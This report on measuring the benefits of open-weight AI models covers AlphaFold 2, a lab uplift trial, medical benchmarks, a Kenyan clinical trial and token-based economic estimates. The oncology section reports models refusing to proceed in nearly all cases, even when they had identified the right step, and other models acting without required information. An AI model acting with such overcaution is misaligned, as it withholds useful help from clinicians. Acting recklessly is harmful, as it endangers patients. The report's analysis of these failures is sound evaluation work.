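AlphaFold 2 provides the best evidence so far of how a freely available AI model changed a science. It predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which help biologists understand what the proteins do and how a drug might act on them. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures. A year later the database held more than 200 million.

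Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, evaluated the effects of AlphaFold 2 for the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. They compared papers, researchers and laboratories that built on AlphaFold 2 with ordinary structural biology, the field that studies protein shapes. They also tracked three groups of people who built on other highly cited recent advances: other AI methods for predicting proteins, methods without AI, and other work in structural biology. These groups help because early adopters of any new method may already be more productive.

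| Outcome | AlphaFold 2 compared with ordinary structural biology | How other recent advances did |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental protein structures submitted | 45–49% more | Smaller increases |
| Papers per researcher | 2.5% more | Similar |
| Citations per paper | 28.9% more | Similar |
| Chance that a clinical article cites the paper | About double | Smaller increases |
| Chance that a patent cites the work | 23–34% higher | Similar |

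AlphaFold 2 stands out in the first and fourth rows. In the other three, its users did about as well as people who built on other advances, so those gains can't be credited to AlphaFold 2 in particular. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden differences, such as better-funded laboratories adopting the tool first.

The 45–49% figure probably reflects some of this. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, counted every experimental structure deposited in the field's public archive and found that the rate of deposits hardly changed after July 2021. If AlphaFold 2 had made its many users almost 50% more productive, the total should have risen unless everyone else slowed down. Hill and Stein also cite research finding that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind (2025) nevertheless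 reports an increase of over 40% among researchers who use it, citing what it calls an independent analysis. The Innovation Growth Lab, which did the analysis, kept control of the methods and conclusions but acknowledges DeepMind's support.

Hill and Stein avoided the problem of who adopts a tool by comparing proteins instead of people. They took about 547,000 important proteins, of which roughly 8% already had an experimental structure. For those, a prediction added little. For the rest, it was new information. If AlphaFold 2 helped, research on the unsolved proteins should have grown faster than research on the solved ones. In simplified form:

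Effect = (U₁ ÷ U₀) ÷ (S₁ ÷ S₀) − 1

U₀ and U₁ are the numbers of papers about unsolved proteins before and after the release, and S₀ and S₁ are the same counts for solved proteins. Suppose papers about solved proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,100 and papers about unsolved ones from 500 to 660. The first group grew by 10% and the second by 32%, so the effect is 1.32 ÷ 1.10 − 1, or 20%. Hill and Stein's actual estimates run from about 15% to 40%, with the larger effects in later years. They left out papers that reported the structures themselves, to measure the effect on other research.

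One example is a laboratory that knew zebrafish fertilisation required a protein called Bouncer but didn't know how Bouncer recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of a second protein, Tmem81, whose role in reproduction had been unknown. The prediction led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins together recognise Bouncer, and its experiments supported this.

The method assumes that research on both groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold 2. It also measures relative growth, so the result would look the same if scientists had moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones without doing more research overall. That could still be a benefit, since a wider range of proteins gets attention, but the 15–40% is not an increase in total scientific output. Hill and Stein also found no increase in early drug experiments on the unsolved proteins in the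 first three years. That estimate is noisy, and drug companies don't publish much of their early work.

### What openness itself added

Neither study separates the effect of AlphaFold 2 from the effect of publishing the model. In a separate article, the Innovation Growth Lab suggests that being free, accessible and accurate probably helped AlphaFold 2 fit in with existing methods. But for most known proteins, scientists could take the prediction from the database without running the model. If DeepMind had published the database but not the model, the growth that Hill and Stein measured might have been much the same. Scientists needed the model for proteins that the database lacked, such as newly designed ones.

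A developer that publishes results instead of weights can also leave out dangerous results. Hill and Stein note that DeepMind omitted viral proteins from the database for safety reasons, a precaution that is less effective when anyone can run the model. Publishing results works less well for a general language model, because no database could hold the answers to every question scientists might ask.

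AlphaFold 3 is a better case for isolating the effect of openness. DeepMind described it in May 2024 without publishing the code or weights, and offered it through a web server for non-commercial use. It can predict how proteins bind to many more kinds of molecule than AlphaFold 2 can. In November 2024 DeepMind published the code and let academics apply for the weights. By the end of that month, other groups had released downloadable models of the same kind, including Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Researchers therefore waited about four to six months for a substitute.

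An evaluator could compare researchers whose needs the server met with those it excluded or restricted, such as drug companies. If openness mattered, work that relied on structure predictions should have increased much more in the second group than in the first when the downloadable models arrived. The benefit of publishing AlphaFold 3's weights at the start would then be roughly the second group's monthly gain multiplied by the four to six months they had to wait.

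### Uplift studies in the laboratory

Uplift studies avoid most of these difficulties because they randomly assign people to work with or without a model, so researchers don't have to guess who would have chosen to use it. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers use "uplift" mainly for gains in ability that could create risk, but the term also covers beneficial gains. Studies of both kinds of gain use the same design.

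*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

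Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't rule out a small harm or a large gain.

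The trial's result was less clear than benchmarks would have suggested. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But in the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that people may learn a procedure better by watching it than by reading about it.

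The trial was designed to measure danger, so its participants were novices. Most scientific benefit would come through trained researchers, who can spot bad suggestions and use good ones, so the result may underestimate how much the same models help them. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

Hong and colleagues didn't include an open-weight model, and no result from their trial shows what publishing weights would add. A trial designed to find out would recruit research groups whose work might need weights, for example because they want to fine-tune a model on confidential data. It would assign them at random to one of three conditions:

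- **Existing tools:** the closed services and older open-weight models that the groups already use.
- **Service:** the same tools plus the new model through an ordinary service.
- **Weights:** the same tools plus the new model's weights, with freedom to modify them.

The difference between the weights groups and the existing-tools groups estimates what publication adds if the developer would otherwise withhold the model. The difference between the weights groups and the service groups estimates what it adds if the developer would otherwise sell access. Sending copies to all the weights groups would risk a leak like that of the first LLaMA models, so they might have to work on secure computers.

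Such a trial would need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

participants, where p and q are the success rates in the two conditions. Detecting a difference as large as the one in cell growth, 55.3% against 68.8%, takes about 200 people per condition, more than Hong and colleagues had in their whole trial. If weights added only half as much, it would take about 830. The same number of research groups would be harder still to find.

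Measuring progress in finer steps would help. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a pattern that the completion rates did not show. Each research group could also do several tasks, some with the weights and some without, and serve as its own comparison.

The other obstacle is time, because general-purpose open-weight models have recently had substitutes within two to four months. Holding back a model for an eight-week trial would therefore use up nearly half to nearly all of the period in which it offers anything new. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which draws on the same trial, concludes that rigorous long-term studies don't fit commercial release schedules and recommends running trials separately from releases, ideally every six months. Developers could then use the latest trial of a similar model as their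 starting estimate. The paper identifies skilled staff, more than money, as the main shortage.

### Measures a developer can use

The table lists what a developer could collect, in roughly the order it becomes available. As before, N is the number of adopters and V − A is what each gains over the best alternative.

| Measure | When it is available | What it helps estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
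| Science benchmark scores, compared with the best open-weight and closed alternatives | Before release, within days | V − A | Misses what researchers do by modifying the model |
| Scores after fine-tuning on data from several fields | Before release, within weeks | V − A | Covers only the chosen fields |
| Plans for long research tasks, with experts checking the grades | Before release, within weeks | V − A | Doesn't test work at the bench |
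| Researchers' applications for early access, stating why they need weights | During a staged release | N | Applicants may overstate their need |
| Randomised trial with research groups | During a long staged release, or from an earlier model | V − A | Slow, and needs many participants |
| Papers that used the model, sorted by kind of use | A year or more after release | N | Doesn't show what researchers would have used instead |
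| Growth of research on topics the model should help, compared with similar topics | Several years after release | Change in the direction of research | May show a shift and not an increase |

A developer with time for only one new test before release should fine-tune the model for a few sciences and compare it with earlier open-weight models fine-tuned on the same data. This test covers the most common use in Miller and colleagues' sample and measures what the release adds beyond the models researchers can already modify.

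The developer can also make later evaluation easier. Hill and Stein could compare proteins with and without solved structures because a public archive recorded which structures had been solved before AlphaFold 2 arrived. They could trace AlphaFold 2's influence because the hosts of the AlphaFold database ask users to cite particular papers. Before publishing a language model, a developer could record which research topics it expects the model to help and which similar topics it doesn't, and ask researchers to name the exact version they use.

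## Measuring the benefit to health care

In medicine, V and A in the formula for marginal benefit should ideally count patients whose health improved. Developers rarely have that number, so they rely on exam scores, simulated conversations, tests on hospital records and occasional trials with patients. Each kind of evidence supports a narrower claim than a developer may want to make.

### Exam questions

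Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) report that leading models score about 99% on standard exams such as MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam. They cite a review finding that around 64% of health-care evaluations of language models covered only licensing exams and diagnostic tasks.

A score this close to the maximum is nearly useless for estimating what a release adds, because if an older model also scores 99%, there is no difference to measure. Exam questions also include every fact needed to answer them, while patients leave facts out, which is one reason exam scores predicted so little in Bean and colleagues' trial with the British public. A pass shows that a model has much of the textbook knowledge and is worth testing further. A fail is more informative, because a model without that knowledge is unlikely to help a clinic.

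### Conversations graded by rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI researchers built with 262 physicians from 60 countries, replaces multiple-choice questions with 5,000 realistic health conversations. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation. Physicians wrote a rubric for each one, listing things that a good reply should or shouldn't contain and assigning points to each. A second language model, the judge, checks whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned, minus any penalties, divided by the maximum possible.

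The documentation for the version of *HealthBench* in Inspect Evals, an open collection of AI tests, includes a worked example about a woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles and low blood sugar.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 |
| Explains how to monitor her safety | +7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 |
| Tells her to consult her doctor about dosing | +4 |
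| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

A reply that meets the first four criteria and avoids both faults earns all 22 points. A reply that ignores the needles and invents a fact earns 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 points, or 36%.

Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13%, while OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 49% on their own. Physicians who had those models scored 48%. Bedi and colleagues point out that the rubrics reward exhaustive, cautious replies, so the scores don't show that the models are nearly four times as good at medicine. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, and a busy doctor who writes two correct sentences loses most of those points.

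Scores also vary with how the evaluator runs the test. Inspect Evals, using GPT-4o mini as the judge on 250 of the conversations, measured 50.5% for OpenAI's o3, compared with 60% in the original paper. On the hardest conversations, Inspect Evals measured 18% for o1, compared with 8% in the paper. A developer should therefore run its own model and the best older open-weight model on the same conversations with the same judge, and never compare its model's score with a published one.

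Average scores can hide bad replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the best average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was still a third lower, with emergencies among the weak points. Developers should publish both average and worst-case scores. Even a high worst-case score shows only that physicians approve of a model's replies, not that patients understand or follow the advice.

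### Everyday clinical work

Much of the work in a hospital is paperwork, which exams and simulated conversations mostly don't test. Bedi and colleagues built MedHELM, a set of 35 benchmarks covering 121 tasks that language models could do in health care, and tested nine models on it. They worked with 29 clinicians to list the tasks and sorted them into five categories.

| Category | Example of a task | Range of the nine models' average scores (0 to 1) |
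|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | Answering messages from patients | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | Writing discharge instructions | 0.74–0.85 |
| Medical research assistance | Summarising the literature | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | Suggesting a diagnosis | 0.61–0.76 |
| Administration and workflow | Assigning billing codes | 0.53–0.63 |

Based on these scores, a hospital might pilot a model on draft notes well before billing codes. The scores also allow the comparison that matters for a release decision, between a new open-weight model and an earlier one. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, averaged 0.75 across all 35 benchmarks and won 66% of its head-to-head comparisons with other models. The earlier open-weight Llama 3.3 averaged 0.69 and won 30%. For a hospital that could run either model on its own machines, R1 added 0.06 points on average,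 a much smaller gain than the win rates suggest.

Thirteen of the benchmarks require free-text responses, which a jury of three language models grades. To check the jury, Bedi and colleagues compared its grades with clinicians' grades on 56 pieces of text. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and around 0 is no agreement, the jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.43.

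This is weak evidence that the jury grades as well as a doctor. The sample has so few texts that the jury's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.69. On the 31 clinical notes in the sample, the jury did worse than the clinicians (0.31 compared with 0.46). A figure of 0.43 also means that the clinicians often disagreed about what a good answer was, so a developer should give little weight to a small lead on these benchmarks.

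### Cancer decisions

A doctor treating cancer has to decide which guideline applies and whether there is enough information to act on it. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 such decisions. Of these, 1,586 came from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres, and 419 came from published reports of individual colorectal cancer cases. A fixed computer program, not an AI model, scored the answers. Two oncologists checked a sample of the program's verdicts and agreed with 93% of them.

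The correct answer to the guideline questions is often to stop and ask for more information, such as a genetic test that determines whether a drug could work. Zhang and colleagues counted it as a hard failure when a model went ahead without information the guideline called for, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible for it.

| Model | Weights | Guideline questions correct | Hard failures | Cost of the whole test |
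|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 37.2% | 4.2–7.7% | $20.68 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 32.5% | 4.2–7.7% | $3.73 |
| GLM-5 | Open | 32.2% | 4.2–7.7% | $2.07 |
| Qwen 3.6-Plus | Open | 31.8% | 4.2–7.7% | $2.26 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 31.5% | 4.2–7.7% | $3.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 30.2% | 20.6% | $38.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 27.7% | 4.2–7.7% | $10.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 23.0% | 4.2–7.7% | $9.63 |
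| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 15.8% | 20.9% | $16.03 |

The seven models in the 4.2–7.7% range are all five that the study classes as open-weight, plus Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low rate therefore can't be a benefit of openness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two models with high rates were tuned to be decisive.

Caution also makes a model look safer on this measure than it would be in use. A model that always asked for more information would never have a hard failure, but it wouldn't be useful to an oncologist. The seven cautious models chose to proceed, or to send the patient down another route, in only 5–9% of cases. Several of them named the right next step in their reasoning but didn't choose it, as Qwen 3.6-Plus did in 9.1% of cases.

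On 42.1% of the questions, none of the nine models answered correctly, so a hospital gains nothing on those decisions by switching from one model to another. The most expensive run cost about two cents per decision and the cheapest about a tenth of a cent, a difference that hardly matters next to the cost of an oncologist's time.

The study provides little evidence about patient care. It involved no patients, and no doctors who might have caught a bad recommendation or been misled by one. On the case reports, an answer counted as correct if it matched the drugs the treating doctors used, and these cases were unusual enough to publish. Zhang and colleagues ran every model through an online service, so the costs aren't what a hospital would pay to run its own. They also left out smaller models such as Llama and Mistral, the ones a hospital with a single server could use.

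### Tests on real patient records

Real patient records are full of abbreviations, gaps and contradictions that test questions lack, but for a long time researchers rarely used them to evaluate models. According to *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, a review of 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024 found that only 5% had used real patient data. Only 1.2% had checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, events that a model gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time.

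The share has risen since then. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025, of which 1,048 (23%) used real patient data. The two reviews used different methods, so part of the increase may come from how they classified studies. A review of a single specialty, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, found a similar share (24%), and another quarter of its studies didn't explain where their data came from. At least a quarter of the studies that Chen and colleagues found were also small, with fewer than 30 cases.

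Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, tested seven models on 50 inpatient records from ten Chinese hospitals. After dropping three flawed admission notes, they asked each model for a diagnosis and compared it with the one specialists had confirmed. DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-4o each got 30 of 47 (64%) right. R1 was slightly worse at summarising records (83.5% compared with 87.5%).

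With 47 patients, the true accuracy of either model could be from about 50% to 76%, so the tie doesn't prove that they are equally good. Yang and colleagues also translated the Chinese records into English and used DeepSeek's online platform. A hospital considering R1 would run it on Chinese records on its own servers, possibly in a compressed version, so it would need to repeat the test under those conditions.

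A developer could ask a few hospitals to run this kind of test during a staged release. If the new model diagnoses more of a hospital's past patients correctly than the open-weight model the hospital already has, the developer can claim a gain in capability on real cases. The test doesn't measure whether the hospital's doctors would make better decisions with the new model.

### Trials with patients

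Of the 1,048 studies with real patient data that Chen and colleagues found, 19 were prospective randomised trials. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a dilemma in planning such a trial. Researchers can measure an outcome closely tied to the model, such as the quality of a doctor's notes, or one that matters much more but is influenced by many other factors, such as deaths.

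A trial in Kenya measured both. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied AI Consult, a tool built into the electronic records of 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health. Patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of family doctors in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and checked whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

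An expert panel reviewed 2,000 of the visits. Officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of patients in the comparison group. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% cut to an 8% increase. The adjustment probably matters so much because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the comparison group.

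Michigan Public (2026) reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which readers could easily mistake for a fall in the raw count. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's investigators, told the broadcaster that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a difference.

The trial also showed how a model's benefit can be lost when clinicians don't follow its advice. When the tool found a serious problem, it raised a red alert. The panel reviewed 1,000 of these and judged 92% of the advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. In most cases the panel thought the officer's choice was unjustified. A developer who estimates the benefit by multiplying a model's accuracy by the number of patients is assuming that clinicians always follow its advice.

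The trial compared a tool with no tool, so its result estimates V − A only for clinics that would otherwise have no AI.

Smaller studies can come before a randomised trial. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes one in which a Google chatbot interviewed 98 patients before their appointments while clinicians monitored the conversations. The clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety, though they clarified clinical points in five and the researchers flagged one invented statement. These results are good enough to justify a randomised trial, but they don't show that the patients were better off.

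### Hospitals that run open-weight models

By May 2025, more than 820 Chinese hospitals had deployed DeepSeek's models, according to Yang and colleagues. Adoption on this scale shows that the models met a need hospitals couldn't easily meet otherwise, or at least that managers thought so. Evidence about the effect on patients is much weaker. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 353 articles published between January and November 2025, and rated two-thirds as low-quality evidence and 24 as high-quality. It reported that randomised trials of outcomes that matter to patients were notably absent.

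*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) gives the most informative account of use. It describes an assistant at a European university hospital, based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, that runs on the hospital's own servers and works inside its patient records. In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, 64% used it daily. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and over five months 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information, summarise records or draft notes.

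The 1,028 users averaged about three conversations each per month, so multiplying their number by the time a keen pilot physician saves each day would probably overstate the total time saved. The usage figures also don't measure whether anyone received better care. Staff gave less feedback after the pilot, and Yuksel concludes that hospitals need automatic monitoring as well as voluntary reports.

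A developer estimating N for a large model should look for hospitals that, like this one, already have the servers and staff to run it. For this hospital, the baseline for the next release is Qwen3-235B.

### What the weights add

Any good model can summarise a record. The table lists four gains in health care that may come from the weights themselves.

| What the weights allow | How to measure the gain | What could provide it without the weights |
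|---|---|---|
| Patient data stays on site | Patients treated where the rules bar every closed service | A closed model on a host that the regulator accepts |
| A fixed version | Staff hours saved on repeat checks, and errors avoided after unnoticed changes | A provider's commitment to keep a version running |
| Local fine-tuning | Accuracy on the hospital's own records, compared with the untuned model and the best service | A provider's fine-tuning service |
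| Lower cost | Full cost per patient, including servers and staff | A cheaper closed model |

The largest benefit of open-weight models for hospitals with strict privacy rules is probably that data can stay on site, but this benefit is zero wherever the rules allow an outside service.

The oncology study gives unusually clear evidence for the value of being able to keep the same model version. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the share of guideline questions answered correctly fell from 23.0% to 15.8%, and the number of times the model acted when it should have stopped rose from 56 to 158. A hospital whose provider replaced the first model with the second would have had a more dangerous assistant. Such replacements also affect evaluators. When Inspect Evals repeated the HealthBench tests in February 2026, it had to use a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro because the original paper's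 March 2025 version was no longer available.

Part of this benefit is easy to measure in working hours. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an oncologist would need about 67 hours to review answers to all 2,005 questions. If a provider changed its model three times a year and the hospital repeated the review each time, a fixed version would save about 200 hours a year. The saving would be smaller in practice, because a fixed model falls behind the guidelines, and the hospital would eventually replace it and repeat the review.

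The gain from fine-tuning depends on what simpler methods can do. The European hospital adapted its assistant by retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Retrieval works with closed models too, so a developer who claims a benefit from local fine-tuning should show that a fine-tuned model beats the same model with retrieval.

Cost is often the weakest of the four. In the Kenyan trial the language model cost $0.04 per patient, so a model that was free to run would save $4,000 per 100,000 patients. A single server could cost more than that.

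### Clinical net benefit

Suppose a hospital wants a model to flag patients who may have a dangerous infection, so that doctors can treat them early. The model will find some real cases, called true positives, and raise some false alarms, called false positives. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to its value, because missing an infection is much worse than treating someone unnecessarily. Clinical researchers combine the two in a measure called net benefit:

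Net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. The treatment threshold, p, is the probability of infection at which a doctor would be equally willing to treat or not. If doctors treat anyone with at least a 10% chance of infection, they are willing to give nine unnecessary treatments to catch one infection. A false positive then counts as one-ninth of a true positive, since 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 1/9.

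Suppose the hospital tests two open-weight models on 1,000 past patients, of whom 100 had the infection.

| | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 80 | 90 | 0.080 − 0.090 ÷ 9 = 0.070 |
| Older model | 70 | 126 | 0.070 − 0.126 ÷ 9 = 0.056 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.100 − 0.900 ÷ 9 = 0 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new model adds 0.014, equivalent to 14 more correct detections per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms. Ten of the 14 come from infections that only the new model finds, and four come from its 36 fewer false alarms. This gain is V − A in medical units. If the hospital sees 2,000 such patients a month and a substitute would arrive in six months, the release is worth 168 net detections at that hospital.

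The gain depends on the threshold. If both models simply answer yes or no, each model's counts of true and false positives stay the same at every threshold, and the gain is about 12 per 1,000 at a threshold of 5% and 19 at 20%. If the models give probabilities, the hospital has to recount them at each threshold, and the result is reliable only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Researchers rarely check calibration, as the 1.2% figure shows.

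The example has other weaknesses. With only 100 infected patients, a lead of 80 to 70 could easily be chance, so the hospital should report a range. The example also assumes that doctors act on every alert. If they acted on a random half, the gain would fall from 14 to 7. And if the hospital is allowed to use a closed service with a net benefit of 0.068, publishing the weights adds only 2 detections per 1,000.

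### Quality-adjusted life years

To compare or add different kinds of health gain, such as net detections of an infection, faster diagnoses of cancer and better control of diabetes, economists convert them to quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year in a state of health that people rate as 70% as good as full health counts as 0.7 QALYs.

If catching an infection early gains the average patient 0.5 QALYs, the new model's 14 net detections are worth 7 QALYs per 1,000 patients. The 0.5 has to come from trials of early treatment, because tests of the model don't measure it. It may be too high here, because the ten infections that only the new model catches could be milder than average, or doctors might have found them a day later anyway.

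Multiplying net detections by 0.5 also counts every false alarm as a loss of health. At a 10% threshold, each one counts as a ninth of 0.5 QALYs, or about 20 days of healthy life, which seems like a lot for an unnecessary course of antibiotics. If the true loss were 0.01 QALYs, or about four days, the gain would be 10 × 0.5 + 36 × 0.01, or about 5.4 QALYs instead of 7. The hospital's doctors may have chosen 10% to save beds and staff time as well as to protect patients. In that case, an analyst who subtracts the cost of beds and staff time separately would count it twice.

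Costs can cancel out a health gain. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, language models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Suppose a health service would pay $50,000 for a QALY, so that 7 QALYs are worth $350,000. If the new model led doctors to order $400 more in tests per patient than the older one did, the extra $400,000 across 1,000 patients would exceed the value of the gain.

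QALYs also count a year of healthy life the same no matter who gains it, so a total can't show whether the benefit went to patients who already had good care. The analyst should report separately who gained.

Real data, such as the Kenyan trial's, are hard to convert to QALYs. Agweyu and colleagues' estimate corresponds to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. But a treatment failure could be a death or a symptom that hadn't cleared up after two weeks, and these differ enormously in QALYs. An analyst would need separate counts of deaths, hospital stays and lingering symptoms, and the trial had only six deaths.

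## Measuring use, cost savings and economic value

In programming, customer service and most other commercial work, a developer can express V and A in dollars, because users pay either for each request or for the machines that run the model. Developers usually start with public counts of use, which help to estimate N, the number of adopters, but not what each adopter gained.

### Downloads and derived models

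Hugging Face publishes download counts for the models it hosts. Özcan and colleagues report that five of the site's ten most downloaded text-generation models in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, which suggests that new releases spread quickly. But download counts can differ widely from the number of users. A company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated software test that downloads a fresh copy every night adds about 30 downloads a month without serving any users.

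The number of derived models (fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions that other people publish) is better evidence that people are modifying the weights. But publishing a version costs almost nothing, so many may have no users. The count also misses unpublished versions, such as a model that a hospital fine-tunes on confidential records. Hugging Face now hosts over two million models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

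### Tokens

The best public data on use come from gateways, services that let software developers send requests to many companies' models through one interface. Gateways count tokens, the short pieces of text (roughly a word each) that a model reads and writes. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that open-weight models processed an average of 21% of tokens on OpenRouter, the leading gateway, from May to September 2025. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put the share at 45% in August 2025 and 25% that December. Both teams used OpenRouter's data, yet the weekly share that Nagle and Yue measured never rose much above 30%. The teams may have classified some models differently, so a ten-point gap between two studies is weak evidence of a real difference in use.

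The share has risen since then. The investor Tunguz calculated from a later snapshot that open-weight models processed 69% of the tokens on OpenRouter's named models. On a rival gateway run by the software company Vercel, their share rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Vercel counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight developers. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a record share of 62% on 22 August and a share of about half over the latest two months.

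These shares are a poor measure of value. In July, open-weight models handled 36% of Vercel's tokens but accounted for only 8.6% of spending. On OpenRouter, Anthropic had about 12% of tokens and roughly half of spending, according to Fortune (2026). Token counts also depend on how a model works. Kimi K3, which Moonshot built for long tasks, used about twelve times as many tokens per request on Vercel as its predecessor.

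Gateway data also exclude anyone who runs a model privately. The European hospital whose staff had 14,910 conversations with its own copy of Qwen3 would not appear in these figures. Users who can't send their data to an outside service often gain the most from published weights, so the data leave out some of the people who matter most to a release decision.

Repeat use is better evidence of benefit than volume, because people who get nothing from a model tend to leave. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) grouped OpenRouter users by the month they first used a model. The team works for OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz. About 40% of those who started with the closed Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were using it five months later. Few users from any starting month kept using Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. Some of DeepSeek's users left and came back, apparently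 after trying alternatives.

### The $25 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue made the most ambitious attempt to estimate dollar values from this kind of data. They found that closed models accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and 96% of its revenue. The average price, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight models. Open-weight models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

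To estimate what users could have saved, the study checked, for each closed model in each week from June to August 2025, whether any open-weight model had both a higher benchmark score and a lower price. If one did, the study calculated the saving from moving all of the closed model's use to it. Qwen3 235B, for example, scored 0.75 on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00. If none did, the study left the use where it was. The estimate therefore doesn't assume that anyone accepts lower scores, even though open-weight models score lower on average.

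Nagle and Yue repeated the calculation with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among several suitable open-weight models. The savings ranged from 57% to 80% of all spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%. They then applied the median to the whole market for models sold through APIs, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025 by extrapolating from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies:

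0.706 × $35.1 billion = $24.8 billion a year

With other savings rates and estimates of the market's size, the result ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

The $24.8 billion is money that users could have saved but didn't. They could have saved some of it by moving to newer, cheaper closed models instead of open-weight ones. To value the open-weight models that people did use, Nagle and Yue calculated how much more those users would have paid for the cheapest closed model with an equal or better score. The extra cost would have been between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, at most a twentieth of the $24.8 billion.

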